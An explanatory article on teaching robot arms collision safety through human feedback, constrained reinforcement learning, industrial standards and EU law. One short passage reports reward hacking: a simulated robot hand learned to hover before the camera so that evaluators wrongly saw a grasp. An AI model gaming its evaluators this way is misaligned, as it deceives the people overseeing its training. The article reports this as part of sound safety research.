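# Teaching robots to avoid collisions from human feedback, and why safety limits are harder to learn than rewards

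## Rewards, costs and human feedback: what the robot is taught

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that score better. The approach suits robots because people can usually tell a good movement from a bad one long before they can write out the motor commands for it. A robot that works beside people must also do its job without hitting anyone. Engineers can write down part of this requirement as distances and speeds. The rest, such as how close a moving arm may come to somebody's face or whether a fast pass behind their back is acceptable, depends on human judgement. For years, researchers have collected human judgements and fitted models to them to learn rewards, the scores that describe how well a task is going. More recently, they have begun to do the same for safety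 limits, and several features of the problem suggest that this is harder.

### An arm at a packing bench

Suppose a robot arm lifts boxes off a conveyor and sets them on a bench, where a co-worker packs them. Cameras and joint sensors supply the *state*, which consists of the angle and speed of each joint and the positions of the box and the co-worker's hands. An *action* is a set of motor commands, one for each joint. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the arm's next action based on the state, and in current research it is usually a neural network. In this setting, which engineers call *continuous control*, states and actions are real numbers rather than choices from a short list, and the policy picks a new action many times a second.

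A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from the moment a box arrives until it rests on the bench. A *segment* is a stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the arm swings past the co-worker's shoulder.

Each step of a trajectory carries two numbers. The *reward* describes how well the task is going: a little for every centimetre the box moves towards the bench, say, and a bonus when it lands there. The *cost* describes how unsafe the step is. In its simplest form it equals 1 whenever the arm touches the co-worker or enters a zone around their hands, and 0 otherwise. If the policy acts twenty times a second, an arm that lingers in the zone for half a second runs up a cost of 10. What matters in training is the sum of each number over the whole trajectory. (Many papers shrink the later terms of the sum by a discount factor slightly below 1. The arithmetic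 below leaves it out.)

The shortest path from the conveyor to the bench may pass over the co-worker's hands, so the trajectory with the highest reward may have an unacceptable cost.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A hand-written reward is easy to get wrong. If the arm earns reward only for speed, it may learn to drop boxes from a height. Reward learning instead estimates the reward from human judgements. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) describes the conventional procedure as fitting a reward model to people's preferences, then training a policy on the rewards the model predicts.

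In the fitting phase a person watches two segments and picks the better one. This judgement is a *comparison*. Somebody who could not say whether a movement deserves a 6 or a 7 can often still say which of two movements they prefer. The reward model, itself a neural network, assigns a reward to every step of both segments and adds them up, which gives segment A a score R(A) and segment B a score R(B). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, then turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

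P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training compares this prediction with the choice the person made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. With scores of 3 for A and 2 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, training raises B's score and lowers A's, and over many comparisons the model learns rewards that reproduce most of the choices. Because the person compared whole segments, the model has to infer which steps led to the choice, such as the early lift, the swing or the slightly clumsy landing. Researchers call this problem *credit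 assignment*, and it gets harder as segments get longer.

The same formula works for safety with the sign reversed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) treat the segment with the lower total cost as the more likely choice. They warn that comparisons show which of two costs is higher, but not how large they are.

### A limit on total cost

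The standard model of safe learning is the *constrained Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The problem reads:

maximise the expected sum of rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d

"Expected" means the average over many runs, since boxes arrive at different angles and the co-worker moves about. The number d is the *safety limit*, also called the threshold or the budget. A limit on an average permits some collisions as long as other runs make up for them. To come closer to a guarantee, *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on hard constraints, sets d to 0 for all the methods it compares. Researchers have also tried limits on the probability of a high total, on the average of the worst runs, and on each state separately. Limiting the expected total is still the most common choice, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and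 colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI, gives two reasons to set a safety limit rather than subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. The first is that nobody can check before training which size of penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing, for instance an arm that stays folded against its base. The second is that a fixed penalty doesn't address the requirement to be safe during training, as opposed to at the end of it.

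A *multiplier* takes over the choice of penalty. It is a weight on cost, usually written λ, that training raises when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not. The policy trains on one combined score, reward minus λ times cost. After each batch of runs the algorithm measures the average total cost and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − d), but never below 0

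Suppose the limit is 20, the arm's runs have an average cost of 27, and the step size is 0.01. The average is 7 over the limit, so the weight rises by 0.07, say from 0.50 to 0.57. Each unsafe step now cancels 0.57 of reward instead of 0.50. A detour around the co-worker's hands that was too slow to be worthwhile at the old weight may be worthwhile at the new one. If the next batch has an average cost of only 15, the weight falls by 0.05.

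The rule comes from an old optimisation technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, which combines the reward and the cost limit into one expression, expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d). Training adjusts the policy to increase this expression and λ to decrease it. The slope of the expression with respect to λ is d minus the expected cost, so a downhill step increases λ exactly when the expected cost exceeds the limit d.

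*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts the multiplier at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. It uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, so the change is no longer a simple product as in the example. The paper reports that a higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can interfere with the task, and that a high learning rate makes the multiplier oscillate. A more basic weakness is that, although the multiplier saves the designer from guessing the penalty, it rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. This is tolerable in a simulator but would be much less so with a real robot.

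Some researchers doubt that constraints make it easier to tell a machine what people want, because somebody still has to specify the cost. In their view, the constraint only moves the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that any technique for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that costs may be easier to learn and to carry from one task to the next. Their example is the rule "do not physically strike a human", which holds whatever the robot is building. If a packing line switches from boxes to bottles, the arm needs a new reward, but the rule about the co-worker's hands can stay. The argument for reuse is plausible, but it does not show how hard the cost is to learn the first time, and the paper contains no experiment with costs learned from people.

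### What a person can tell the robot

A person at the packing bench, or a supervisor who watches recordings of it, can give feedback in several forms.

| Feedback | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Watches two trajectories or segments and picks the better one, or the safer one |
| Safety label on a trajectory | Watches one run and answers yes or no: was it safe? |
| Label on a single step | Goes through a run moment by moment and marks the unsafe ones |
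| Stop | Halts the arm while it is moving |
| Correction | Pushes or steers the arm onto a different path |

Labeling every step of a 1,000-step run takes a thousand answers, compared with one for labeling the whole trajectory. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) instead collects labels on segments of adjustable length. Shorter segments make credit assignment easier but take the person more effort. The paper favors yes-or-no answers over numerical ratings because earlier work found that people give numbers less consistently.

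Papers define even a yes-or-no safety label differently. Chirra and colleagues ask the evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if it contains a single unsafe step, because labels would be less consistent if evaluators counted unsafe steps or relied on personal impressions. Li and colleagues define a safe trajectory as one whose total true cost stays within the limit. Suppose the arm brushes the co-worker's sleeve once for a tenth of a second and otherwise keeps well clear. That run is unsafe under the single-step rule but safe under the total-cost rule with a limit of 20. Models trained on the two kinds of labels therefore learn different definitions of safety.

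Stops and corrections happen while the arm is moving, so their timing is informative. A stop marks a particular moment, but it prevents anyone from seeing what the arm would have done next. A correction also hints at what the arm should have done instead.

Much of the research uses *simulated feedback*, in which a program produces the labels instead of a person. Chirra and colleagues, for example, use a script that reads the true cost from the simulator, and they acknowledge that real feedback is often noisier. Simulated feedback provides thousands of labels for free and lets researchers measure exactly how far a learned cost departs from the true one, but it leaves out fatigue, inattention and disagreement between people about what "too close" means. Gong and colleagues test their method on both simulated and human feedback, which makes their results more informative on this point.

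### Safety Gymnasium and the yardstick

Researchers can produce labels from a true cost only in an environment that defines one. Most work on learned costs uses Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ji and colleagues built on Ray and colleagues' earlier Safety Gym. It returns the reward and the cost separately at every step. The robots include Point (which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards on a flat plane), a car with two driven wheels, and four-legged machines called Doggo and Ant. In the Goal task, the robot goes to a marked spot, and then a new spot appears. In Push, the task most like the packing arm's, it moves a box to the spot. In Button, it has to touch the right button among several.

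Obstacles lie between the robot and its target. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should avoid. Vases are fragile objects, pillars are fixed columns, and "gremlins" are moving objects. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards that count towards cost and one vase that does not for the first level with obstacles. The next level has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which count. At each step, the robot receives a reward proportional to how much closer it has moved to its goal, with a bonus on arrival. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random between episodes, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

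In the obstacle tasks of the original suite, the cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25, which allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps, and later papers have largely kept that number. The total reflects how long unsafe interactions last but not how severe they are. A robot that stays in one hazard for 25 steps accumulates the same cost as one that enters 25 hazards for one step each, and a gentle touch on a vase adds as much as a hard one. None of the obstacles is a person. Ji and colleagues list among their limitations that they have not fully covered the human-centred constraints that matter when people and machines work together, and that results from the simulator may not carry over to physical robots.

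The usual baseline on these tasks is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a popular reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. It doesn't account for cost on its own, so PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier. Ray and colleagues trained both three times in each of 18 environments. PPO-Lagrangian cut the average excess over the cost limit to 2.6% of plain PPO's and kept 24% of the reward. Constrained policy optimisation, a rival method, kept 78% of the reward but still had 59% of the excess. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward and stayed within the limit largely because it failed to do the tasks.

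Researchers who learn a cost from feedback use PPO-Lagrangian to compare a policy trained with the learned cost against one trained with the true cost. Chirra and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian for both policies, so any difference between them should come mainly from errors in the learned cost rather than from the training algorithm. They treat the policy trained with the true cost as an upper bound to match. They also compare its best run with the average of the runs with the learned cost, which makes the test stricter.

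PPO-Lagrangian trained with the true cost is still an imperfect yardstick. In the results of Ji and colleagues, it finished the easier Goal task with the Point robot at a cost of 37.62, about 50% above the limit of 25. An older implementation of the same algorithm finished at 77% of the limit on the same task and earned more reward. Part of any overshoot may therefore come from the multiplier or the code rather than from human feedback. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-learning methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, on a faster simulator and found that none dominated across tasks. Limits also vary between papers, so their costs should be compared with care. Chirra and colleagues allow a cost of 40 in the Goal tasks and 35 in Push, while *TraCeS* (2025), a method that learns from labels on whole trajectories, judges its policies against a limit of 25.

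When the true cost is available, the algorithm has a cost for every step and a limit on the total. Methods that learn from people lack one or both. *TraCeS* groups competing methods by whether they have both the cost and the limit, only the limit, or neither. Chirra and colleagues learn the cost but assume that the limit is known, reasoning that an organisation will often have fixed an acceptable level of risk in advance. Li and colleagues treat both as unknown. Reward learning doesn't involve this choice, because the policy only has to make the total reward as large as possible and has no threshold to meet.

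## Collision rules written by hand: distances, forces and stopping

Engineers who install a robot arm in a factory usually start with a published standard rather than human feedback. The standard sets how far the arm must stay from people, how hard it may touch them and when it must stop. This fixes the cost function and its limit in advance, whereas Li and colleagues try to recover both from people's judgements.

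### The standard for shared workspaces

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, and part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, load and surroundings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the second edition of part 2 in February 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. The new edition includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

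The text deliberately avoids the popular term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on what the arm does and carries. A small hot metal bolt may be more dangerous to carry than a large box of paper tissues. A certificate for the packing arm alone is not enough, so the company that installs it has to assess the arm, boxes, bench and co-worker together.

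The standard offers two main ways to let a person near an arm that moves under its own control. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps a gap between them and stops the arm if the gap gets too small. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but caps how hard it can be. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow it too, while the annex on contact limits is informative, meaning it is only guidance.

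### How far away the arm has to stay

The gap has to be large enough for the arm to come to rest before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it by adding up everything that can shrink the gap between the moment a sensor detects the person and the moment the arm stands still:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the arm and v_r is the arm's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from detection until the brakes engage, and T_s is the stopping time after that. B is the distance the arm travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm. The specification splits C into several terms.

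Suppose the co-worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default when no sensor measures the person's speed. The arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3.

| What shrinks the gap | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The arm moves before the brakes engage | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
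| The arm moves while braking evenly | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Allowance for reach and measurement error | given | 0.15 m |
| Separation distance | sum | 1.04 m |

The division by two is there because the arm averages 0.5 m/s while braking evenly. More than half of the total distance comes from the person's own walking, so slowing the arm shortens the distance mostly because the arm stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. At 0.25 m/s with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.075 seconds, and the distance falls to about 0.46 m.

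In a constrained Markov decision process, this rule is a cost of 1 for every step in which the moving arm is closer than S, with a safety limit of 0. A computer can check it many times a second without anybody watching. The same position may be safe at one speed and unsafe at another, so a person's label on a single moment can't establish whether that position is safe at other speeds.

The arm has to put boxes on the packing bench, where the co-worker's hands are. If it had to keep a gap of 1.04 m, or even 0.46 m, it would stop on nearly every delivery unless the co-worker stepped back. For the two to work side by side, the installer has to permit some contact and limit its force.

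### How hard the arm may touch

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes clamping, in which the arm traps a body part against something such as a bench, from a brief bump, after which the body part can recoil. For clamping, it allows up to 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the hand and 210 on the back or shoulders. (A newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple.) For a brief bump, it doubles the limits for most of the body, but not for the face.

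The specification also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area. An arm can stay within the force limit and still hurt somebody if it pushes through a small area. A push of 50 newtons through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres gives 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a metal corner of 0.1 square centimetres gives 500, which is more than the specification permits for clamping on any part of the body.

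The pressure limits rest on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The written rule therefore also uses human feedback, which researchers collected once, under controlled conditions, about one well-defined sensation. The specification then turned that feedback into fixed numbers.

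### Training a robot under a given rule

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can produce unexpected movements. One remedy is a *shield*, a separate program that checks whether the arm may carry out each movement the policy proposes. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) provides such a shield along with eight simulated tasks, including handing over objects and lifting a board together with a person. The simulated person replays movements recorded from real people.

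An action of the policy lasts about 200 milliseconds, and a person can move a good deal in that time. The shield therefore checks 25 times during each action:

1. It computes the path the policy intends.
2. It computes a failsafe path, which would bring the arm to a safe stop.
3. It joins the next small step of the intended path to a failsafe path that starts where that step ends.
4. It calculates every position that the arm and the person's body could occupy along the way, and checks for a possible collision.
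5. If there is none, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it follows the last failsafe path that passed the check.

The guarantee works like a proof by induction. If the arm starts in a safe state and only takes steps that leave it a verified way to stop, then it always has a verified way to stop. This holds regardless of the policy's quality, so even an untrained policy can explore under the shield. The guarantee does depend on the position and speed of each body part, which are available directly in the simulator but must be measured in a real workplace.

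Stopping before contact would make handovers impossible, so the shield has a second mode that slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second, or two seconds per centimetre, before it can touch anyone. This meets the requirement for painless contact in the 2021 draft of ISO 10218-1 that the researchers used.

These rules don't make the arm good at its tasks. Trained policies solved reaching and picking up objects, and their success rate at picking up was nearly 100% when they were also rewarded for imitating a hand-written expert. None of the methods solved taking an object from a person or stacking blocks with a person. Thumm and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how complicated the handling and human movement are in these tasks.

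An older approach builds the rule into the robot's actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) require several points on the robot to keep a minimum distance from the person's body. Their controller converts the policy's chosen actions into movements that respect these distances. It allows movement in every direction when the robot is far from the person, but reduces movement towards the person as the robot nears the limit. The robot can still slide past. The controller also accounts for the person's movement. The minimum distances are written by hand, but a neural network estimates the distance to the body because the body's shape changes with every gesture.

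In 25 trials with a real robot, a person looked at a phone and reached for objects while the robot delivered a cup of sugar, used in place of water. The robot never hit the person, and it spilled nothing in 96% of the trials. Zero collisions in 25 trials is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. The robot's closest distance from the person averaged 18.5 centimetres, far less than the worked example above would allow. It could get this close because a motion-capture system tracked the person precisely, and Liu and colleagues list the need for near-perfect perception as a limitation. Training in simulation produced about nine collisions in two million steps.

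Some tasks require contact with a person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to pick small objects such as screws from a person's open palm. They set the force limit at 50 newtons, well below the 140 that ISO/TS 15066 allows for clamping a hand. On contact with force F, the safety part of the reward is 50 − F, which is positive below the limit and negative above it.

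The formula has no extra penalty for exceeding the limit. With the final version's weight of 2 and a bonus of 500 for reaching the object, a touch of 10 newtons earns 580 and one of 60 newtons earns 480, ignoring the smaller terms for smoothness and approach. A contact that breaks the rule therefore still earns the policy far more reward than no contact. This is the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues warned about. The weights came from trying five combinations.

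Those weights worked well in simulation. A policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs. Adding the force term cut this to 13%. The final version cut it to 0.2% and succeeded in about 87% of attempts. A method with an automatically adjusted multiplier had the same violation rate but succeeded in only 56% of attempts. Constrained policy optimisation succeeded in 33%, with a violation rate of 2.4%. On this task, a well-tuned penalty beat two methods designed for constraints, but the comparison gives little indication of how much tuning a new task would need.

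Once people were involved, Mulkana and colleagues added a shield rather than rely on the reward. It caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules, which limits the 0.93-kilogram gripper to about 0.8 m/s. The shield strictly guarantees this speed limit. They argue that the energy cap also bounds the force, but that bound depends on how far the person's hand gives way. Energy equals force times distance, so absorbing 0.30 joules over 6 millimetres takes an average force of 50 newtons, and over 3 millimetres it takes 100.

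Contact forces were reassuringly low, staying below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers with twelve participants. In a separate test, however, the gripper ended within a centimetre of its target only half the time, and some participants moved their hands to help it. They had also been told to be cautious. A busy packer would probably be less careful and less helpful. The paper also notes that comfort depends on the duration and area of contact, and leaves how the handovers felt to later work.

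Hand-written costs also work for much larger models. *SafeVLA* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues at Peking University, trains a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or typed instruction into robot movements. The robot fetches objects in simulated homes, and the researchers wrote costs for events such as knocking over fragile items or touching dangerous equipment. Training with a multiplier cut the total cost by about 84% compared with the previous best method, and task success rose by almost four percentage points. These costs are easy to compute because the simulator records what every object is and when something touches it, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has to work this out from its cameras.

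### European law on safety functions that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, although some provisions on the bodies that certify machines took effect earlier.

The law contains special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must make it possible to correct the machine at all times. Safety software must record data about its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A stricter procedure applies when machine learning performs the safety function itself, for instance when a network recognises hands in a camera image and triggers the stop. If such a system is self-evolving, the manufacturer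 cannot certify it alone. A European Parliament summary lists these systems, whether sold separately or built into a machine, among six categories that an outside body must assess.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or might also cover the far more common systems that learn beforehand and then stay fixed. If it covers only the first kind, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the hand detector before shipping it. An arm seems less likely to need that assessment if its learned policy only chooses movements and a conventional laser scanner triggers the stop, because the learned part then performs no safety function.

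Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, machinery no longer falls directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The EU's stated reason is that the Act overlaps with the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal concerning because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes it as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then the general safety requirements apply in full, so the dispute is mostly about how specific the rules for AI will be.

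Another clause matters more for learning from human feedback. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and it forbids the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. If the co-worker keeps waving the arm closer because it is too slow, the arm may learn a more direct route, but it may not shrink its protective distance. Feedback that makes the arm keep further away doesn't raise this problem.

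### Why not write everything down?

When rules like these exist, there is little reason to learn distance and force limits from people. A written rule works from the first day, an inspector can check it with a stopwatch and a force gauge, and nobody has to be hit to provide an example of a collision. A limit learned from a few hundred human judgements has none of these advantages, and it would be reckless to let it replace a working shield.

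The objection is weaker where the danger doesn't lie in distance or force. The formula for the separation distance has no term for the load, apart from its effect on braking, so it gives 1.04 m for both a box of tissues and a tray of knives. ISO excludes some dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, from the standard. For loads that are sharp or merely hot, the installer has to decide in a risk assessment how much more room the co-worker needs. This is also a human judgement, made once for the whole installation by someone who may never pack boxes there.

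These rules leave out fragile goods for a different reason. They are written to protect people, and an arm can break a carton of glasses by setting it down too hard without coming near anyone. An engineer could add a limit on the impact, but the right limit depends on what is in the carton, and the camera shows only cardboard. An experienced packer might know what is inside from the label, the weight or the customer.

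A robot arm that rushes toward a co-worker and stops at exactly the permitted distance has followed the rule, but it may still startle them into jerking back and hitting their head on a shelf. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep psychological stress to the minimum possible, and it requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to communicate, where relevant, what they are about to do and why. It sets no numerical limit for either. A single number would be hard to defend, because how safe people feel beside a robot varies with the person and with how long they have worked with it.

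The standard also covers only working adults in places closed to the public. It excludes service robots, household products and healthcare, where a robot may meet a child or someone who cannot step aside. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Committees will presumably fill some of these gaps with more numerical limits, but they can set them only for quantities that a sensor can measure and that mean roughly the same thing in every workplace.

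It is sensible to keep the written limits as a minimum and have the robot learn only the additional precautions. A learned cost function that is too strict only slows the arm, and if it is too lax about distance, the shield still stops it. But a shield that checks only distance and force doesn't protect against broken glasses or a frightened co-worker, so avoiding those harms depends entirely on what the robot has learned.

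## Learning one reward that includes safety

The simplest way to teach an arm the precautions that no standard covers is to show people pairs of runs and ask which was better overall. A supervisor will prefer a run in which the carton lands gently to one in which it lands with a crunch, and will mark down a run that makes the co-worker flinch. A reward model that reproduces these choices includes the supervisor's view of safety in its reward. Nobody has to define a cost, set a limit or adjust a multiplier, and any ordinary reinforcement learning method can train the policy.

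### A backflip from 900 answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's comparisons can teach a neural network complicated movements. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy practised in a simulator, trying to maximise the reward that a reward model currently predicted. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model kept adjusting to fit all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

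The researchers also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people mainly about the pairs on which the models disagreed. They added to the formula a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. The predicted probability of any choice therefore never exceeds 95%.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained on 700 answers from a person did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Each answer took three to five seconds, so the person worked for less than an hour. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers. In the blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that it produced a much less elegant backflip. Atari games were harder, and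 with 5,500 answers the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but fell well short on others.

Answers from people were between half as useful and just as useful as answers from a script that used the true reward, except on a four-legged robot. There, people did better than the script, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This is encouraging for the single-reward approach, since one sentence of instructions added a second criterion to the same question. A company could likewise ask its supervisors to prefer runs in which the robot keeps clear of the co-worker's hands, but each supervisor would still have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept for more distance.

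People also have to keep giving feedback throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected it all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. A packing arm has a similar problem, because clips of its clumsy early movements don't include a fast, competent swing past somebody's head.

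### What people cannot see on a screen

The standard versions of the robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. That was reasonable for an experiment on human preferences, but at the packing bench, the danger of contact depends largely on force. Two clips may look identical even though the arm presses on the co-worker's hand with 20 newtons in one and 200 in the other.

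Camera angles can also mislead evaluators. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled evaluators into seeing a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. An arm that passes close behind a co-worker's back could similarly look harmless from the front, and a second camera or a distance reading on the screen might help.

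Neither problem is a good argument for a separate safety label, though. Someone judging whether a behavior was safe watches the same video as someone judging which behavior was better, and misses the same things.

### One reward in a box factory

Robots now learn from human judgement outside the simulator. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that the company Physical Intelligence uses to improve a vision-language-action model through practice on real robots. The robots make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes for packaging in a factory.

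People contribute in two ways. Raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into one label, success or failure. During some attempts, an expert also watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. The label determines the reward:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- a large negative number at the last step if it failed

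The faster of two successful attempts therefore scores higher. A second network learns to predict the remaining reward from the camera images, which amounts to predicting how soon the robot will finish. Actions that turn out well enough compared with the prediction are marked as positive in the training data, and the experts' corrections are marked as positive automatically. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, with the mark as an extra input, and always receives the positive mark when the robot is working.

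Training for box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert standing by. Throughput doubled, and the final policy folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit in about 90% of attempts. Most failures came from running out of time.

RECAP has no separate cost and no safety limit, but some accidents still count because they turn a success into a failure. For example, an espresso attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the metal filter holder. The published criteria for box assembly don't mention people. Because each run gets a single yes-or-no label, raters couldn't mark a light touch as a minor fault. If they failed every run in which the arm touched somebody, a brush against a sleeve would be penalized as heavily as a crushed box. But if they ignored such touches, a run that saved a second by brushing the sleeve would score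 higher than one that went around.

Such a label can still remove a particular fault. In one test, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. They started with the shirt in an arrangement that the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. But collar mistakes were common, so the raters had many to mark. If an arm hits somebody once in a thousand runs, a round of 600 attempts will probably include no collisions.

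SafeVLA, the home robot model described earlier, does keep a separate cost, but one that engineers wrote by hand.

### Why one penalty weight can be enough

There is a mathematical case for a single reward. Take three policies for the packing arm. One swings directly over the bench, one makes a detour, and one waits until the co-worker's hands are out of the way. Each touch lasts one step and has a cost of 1. The direct policy touches the co-worker in one run out of five, the detour in one out of twenty, and the waiting policy never does. The safety limit is 0.05. A single reward that includes safety amounts to the return (the total task reward) minus a weight times the cost:

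| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at weight 10 | Score at weight 30 | Score at weight 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0.20 | **8.0** | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Detour | 8 | 0.05 | 7.5 | **6.5** | 4.5 |
| Wait | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |

The limit rules out the direct policy, and the detour earns more than waiting, so the detour is the right choice. The detour also scores highest with any weight on cost between 13.3 and 60. The lower bound is 2 ÷ 0.15, because the direct policy earns 2 more than the detour at an extra cost of 0.15. The upper bound is 3 ÷ 0.05, because the detour earns 3 more than waiting at an extra cost of 0.05. If a supervisor's comparisons treat a touch as being as bad as losing 30 points, the arm will learn to take the detour, even though nobody mentioned a limit.

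Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Then, for some weight, the best penalised score plus weight × limit equals the best return that any policy can earn within the limit. In the example, 6.5 + 30 × 0.05 gives 8, the return of the detour.

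The proof relies on mixing policies. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. If the arm tosses a coin before each run to choose between two policies, its average cost and return give a point on the straight line between theirs. The achievable points therefore form a region without dents, whose upper edge gets flatter as the cost grows. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region from above without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the penalty weight. In the example, 60 and 13.3 are the slopes of the two stretches of the edge that meet at the detour.

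Slater's condition fails for a limit of 0, because no policy can have a negative total cost. In the table, waiting is still the best policy at any weight above 60. But suppose the arm can choose any nonnegative cost, and its return is 5 plus the square root of that cost. The best policy at weight λ then has a cost of 1/(4λ²), which shrinks as the weight grows but is never zero, so no finite weight produces a policy that meets the limit exactly.

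The theorem also guarantees only equal scores, so learning with this reward may still produce the wrong policy. If the limit in the example is 0.10, the best plan is to use the direct policy in one run out of three and the detour in the other two, for a return of 8.67. At the corresponding weight of 13.3, both policies and every mixture of them score 7.33. Because the reward doesn't favor the right mixture, a learning algorithm may settle on the direct policy, which has twice the permitted cost.

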